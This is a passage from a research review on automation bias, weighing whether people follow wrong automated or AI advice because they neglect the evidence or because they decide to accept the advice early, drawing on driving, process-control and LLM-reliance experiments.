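Victor and colleagues concluded that looking at the obstacle was not enough, and that the drivers also needed to understand that they had to act. This is hard to explain with the neglect account if that account is only about where people look. A driver who sees a stationary car and expects the automation to brake has the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Some drivers may instead have been looking at the obstacle while thinking about something else, and an eye tracker could not distinguish the two cases.

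The 28% crash rate doesn't show that looking was useless, because more drivers might have crashed if the reminders had not kept their eyes on the road. The rate also combines crashes into a car with crashes into a garbage bag, which some drivers may have thought was safe to hit.

Automation can change people's gaze and worsen their performance without one causing the other. When people steer by hand, their gaze helps guide their hands, and automatic steering breaks this link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers looked farther ahead more often with automatic steering than when steering by hand. After taking back control to avoid an obstacle, they drove less steadily and came closer to a collision. The broken link between eye and hand could have caused both changes, so a researcher couldn't tell from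 the gaze and driving records alone whether the change in gaze made the driving worse.

### Can withdrawn attention be tested?

The idea of covert attention makes the neglect account hard to refute, because a researcher can suppose that anyone who looked at the evidence and still made an error was not paying attention to it. This explanation is circular if the error is the only sign of inattention.

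Reichenbach and colleagues avoided this circularity by asking students what the readings had shown. A few students failed this test without making an error, so the measure is separate from the error it is meant to explain.

But the questions came after the decision, so they tested memory as well as attention. The group also measured how long students spent on each reading. This measure didn't depend on memory, but it did not identify the students at risk in advance, because the times differed only with the wrong diagnosis.

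Covert neglect, in which students open readings but gradually stop taking them in, is testable, but showing that it causes errors still requires evidence from before the error. If it does cause them, some students should misreport readings even after a correct diagnosis, and those students should make most of the later errors.

### How many errors could full checking have prevented?

The click records put a limit on how many errors came from unopened readings. In the AutoCAMS experiment with 88 students, six of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis had left necessary readings unopened. If opening them would have saved all six, the error rate would have fallen from 12.5% to 5.7%. The same calculation gives different results for the other Berlin experiments:

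| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | If full checking had saved every incomplete checker |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 (74%) | about 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 (43%) | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 5 of 88 (5.7%) |

These reductions are upper bounds because some of the incomplete checkers would probably have made the error anyway. In the experiment with 42 students, at least 31% of those who opened everything still followed the wrong diagnosis. If the seven incomplete checkers had opened the rest and erred at the same rate, about two of them would still have been wrong, so full checking would have prevented five of the 18 errors rather than seven. If they were also more trusting than the others, as the common-cause account suggests, full checking would have prevented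 even fewer.

The bound applies only to the effect of opening the missing readings. A rule that also made everyone slow down might have helped some of the five students in the largest experiment who erred after opening everything. Four of those five could not report the readings correctly. If inattention caused their errors too, overt and covert neglect together could account for 10 of the 11 errors, and full attention would have reduced the error rate to about 1%. This estimate depends on the memory questions, however, while the bound uses only the click records.

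The sample is also small. Six of 11 errors followed an incomplete check, so the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. All three experiments used the same simulation, so we can't infer much from the bound about mammograms or web pages, where the evidence is often ambiguous.

### What correlations can hide

Most evidence that checking prevents errors is correlational. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports, from an analysis planned in advance, that when an AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked on its sources did better. What they read may have helped them, or careful people may both click more and think harder. They may also have clicked because they already suspected a mistake.

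There is some evidence that suspicion comes before checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying how uncertain an AI was about its answer. When the display showed uncertainty about relations in the answer, people clicked links on about 20% of questions the AI got wrong and 12% of those it got right. They also made about twice as many web searches when the AI was wrong (0.34 per question against 0.16). When the display showed uncertainty about the whole answer, people reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Without an uncertainty display, people did not check wrong and right answers at significantly different rates.

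The displays seem to have given people a reason to doubt some answers, which led them to check those answers. This is the early-decision account in reverse, since a provisional judgment determines whether the person looks at all. People who check an answer may therefore have been less likely to accept it even before they opened anything.

Researchers often use mediation analysis to ask whether one thing affects another through a third. Suppose that experimenters praise an aid to one group of 100 people and criticise it to another. The praise leaves 60 of the first group ready to accept whatever the aid displays, compared with 20 of the second. Everyone who is ready to accept skips the evidence and follows wrong advice half the time. Everyone else opens the evidence and follows wrong advice 10% of the time. The expected numbers of errors are

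praised: 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.1 = 34

criticised: 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1 = 18.

Praise reduces the share of people who open the evidence by 40 percentage points (from 80% to 40%), and people who skip the evidence make errors 40 percentage points more often than people who open it. The analysis multiplies these two effects, 0.4 by 0.4, to get 0.16, or 16 more errors per 100 people, which is the whole difference between the groups with and without praise. Someone using this analysis would therefore conclude that praise caused errors entirely by reducing checking.

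If the readiness to accept causes the errors, as the common-cause account holds, forcing everyone to open the evidence would prevent none of them. The experimenters decided at random who heard the praise, so they can trust the effect of praise on looking. But people chose whether to look, so the effect of looking on the final choice is causal only if nothing else influences both, apart from factors the analysis has measured and allowed for. Carefulness, knowledge of the subject and early doubts could all violate this assumption.

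In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people who opened more pages chose better applicants, but a warning that made people open more pages did not significantly improve their choices. More careful people may both open more pages and choose better, which could explain much of the correlation. However, scores were already so high that the warning had little room to improve them.

Few studies of AI advice measure enough to attempt a mediation analysis. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three steps: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. All 18 studies in their summary table examine reliance, but only six examine checking, two examine suspicion, and none examines all three. They note that researchers often observe a change in reliance and assume the steps that led to it. Eye-tracking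 research has a similar gap. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 comparative studies, found no general gaze pattern that marks AI-generated content, and calls for analyses that link gaze to comprehension, trust and decision quality.

### Deciding what people see

Experimenters can avoid self-selection by deciding who sees the evidence. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 employees of a large company to correct AI-written replies to questions about topics such as maternity leave. Each question came with a reference document averaging about 550 words. Half of the eight AI replies were plausible but did not fit the document.

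The researchers tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's reply. One group had to look at the document before seeing the rest of the task. Another had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's. For the third, the software coloured the sentences in the document that were most similar to the AI's reply. Each person did half the tasks with their group's feature and half without it.

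People wrote better replies overall with these features, but the features did not significantly reduce the harm done by false AI replies. If neglect caused the errors, we would expect a reduction, at least among people who had to look at the document first. But the 34 participants were divided among three groups, so only about 11 had to do this, and the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. People also may not have read the document when it was on the screen, and those without the feature could still consult it during the main task.

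People often made mistakes by adding the AI's text to their own correct answer, even when the two conflicted. Someone who has already written the right answer has little need to look at more evidence. These people may have missed the conflict or included both answers to be safe.

Whether people made their own judgment before or after seeing advice mattered more in an experiment that required them to choose. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 descriptions of classroom situations. For each, they had to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed tasks. The misleading AI advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the silence showed a lack of engagement.

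Two groups of 80 people received AI advice that was misleading half the time. One group answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answers. The other saw the advice with the description from the start. When the advice was misleading, the group that answered first had 1.9 times the odds of ending up with both the plan and the reason that experts favoured (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). For example, if 40% of the other group's answers were right, this would mean about 56% for the group that answered first. When the advice was good, the groups did not differ significantly.

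Everyone could see the same description, so hidden or hard-to-reach evidence did not cause the harm. People who saw the advice first may have skimmed the description, as the neglect account suggests, or accepted the advice before thinking about the description, as the early-decision account suggests. Yan did not measure attention and lists other possible explanations, including that people become committed to an answer once they have recorded it. The experiment therefore shows that the order affects errors, but not that it does so through attention.

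*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to see either passages from an article or only an AI explanation. Those who saw only the explanation caught roughly half as many wrong answers. Because of the random assignment, differences in carefulness are unlikely to explain this gap. But the researchers had instructed the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. People may have accepted the wrong answers because they couldn't see the article, or because they often read an argument for the mistake.

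Checking less should usually make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, while being readier to accept answers should mainly make them say yes more often. Signal detection analysis separates these effects. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommends a decision with hypothesis-driven AI, which presents evidence about possible answers without recommending one. Recommendations lowered people's threshold for saying yes by 0.19 compared with a control group, and the threshold fell further between training and testing. Hypothesis-driven AI had no significant effect on the threshold. People spent 48.5 seconds per decision with hypothesis-driven AI and 28.9 seconds with recommendations, but the type of help did not significantly change their accuracy or their ability to tell the cases apart.

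These results fit a change in people's willingness to say yes better than they fit a loss of information. They don't rule out neglect of the evidence, because people could have looked at less of it and made up the difference with information from a good AI recommendation, leaving their overall ability unchanged.

### Which errors does neglect explain?

The case that neglect causes errors is strongest for omission errors, when an aid displays nothing and a person misses a fault on a gauge. The aid gives no advice, so an early decision to accept it can't be the cause. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed the joystick and fuel tasks, people caught nearly all the automation's failures. This is evidence that attention matters, because the change freed people's attention without giving them a new reason to distrust the automation. Metzger and Parasuraman's finding that controllers looked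 at the radar less when they missed a conflict fits the same explanation. But the experiments by Singh and Duley suggest that the neglect must include covert attention, since putting the gauges in view did not solve the problem.

The case that reduced attention causes the errors is weaker for cancers that an aid leaves unmarked. Radiologists had looked near most of the cancers they missed, with or without AI, so directing their eyes to the right place could prevent only some of the misses.

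Neglect also explains only some of the commission errors people make when the evidence clearly contradicts the aid. In the Berlin experiments, unopened readings could account for at most about 40% to 80% of these errors. Inattentive checking may explain most of the rest. Accountability improves accuracy, which also fits the neglect account but doesn't rule out the other accounts.

Reduced attention does not explain errors made by people who take in the evidence and still rely on the machine. A driver who sees an obstacle but expects the car to brake needs to understand the automation better rather than watch the road longer. When the evidence is ambiguous, a person may study it carefully and reasonably decide that the aid is more likely to be right. When the sources are misleading, as many of the search results about ineffective treatments were, reading more of them may make a person more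 confident in a false answer.
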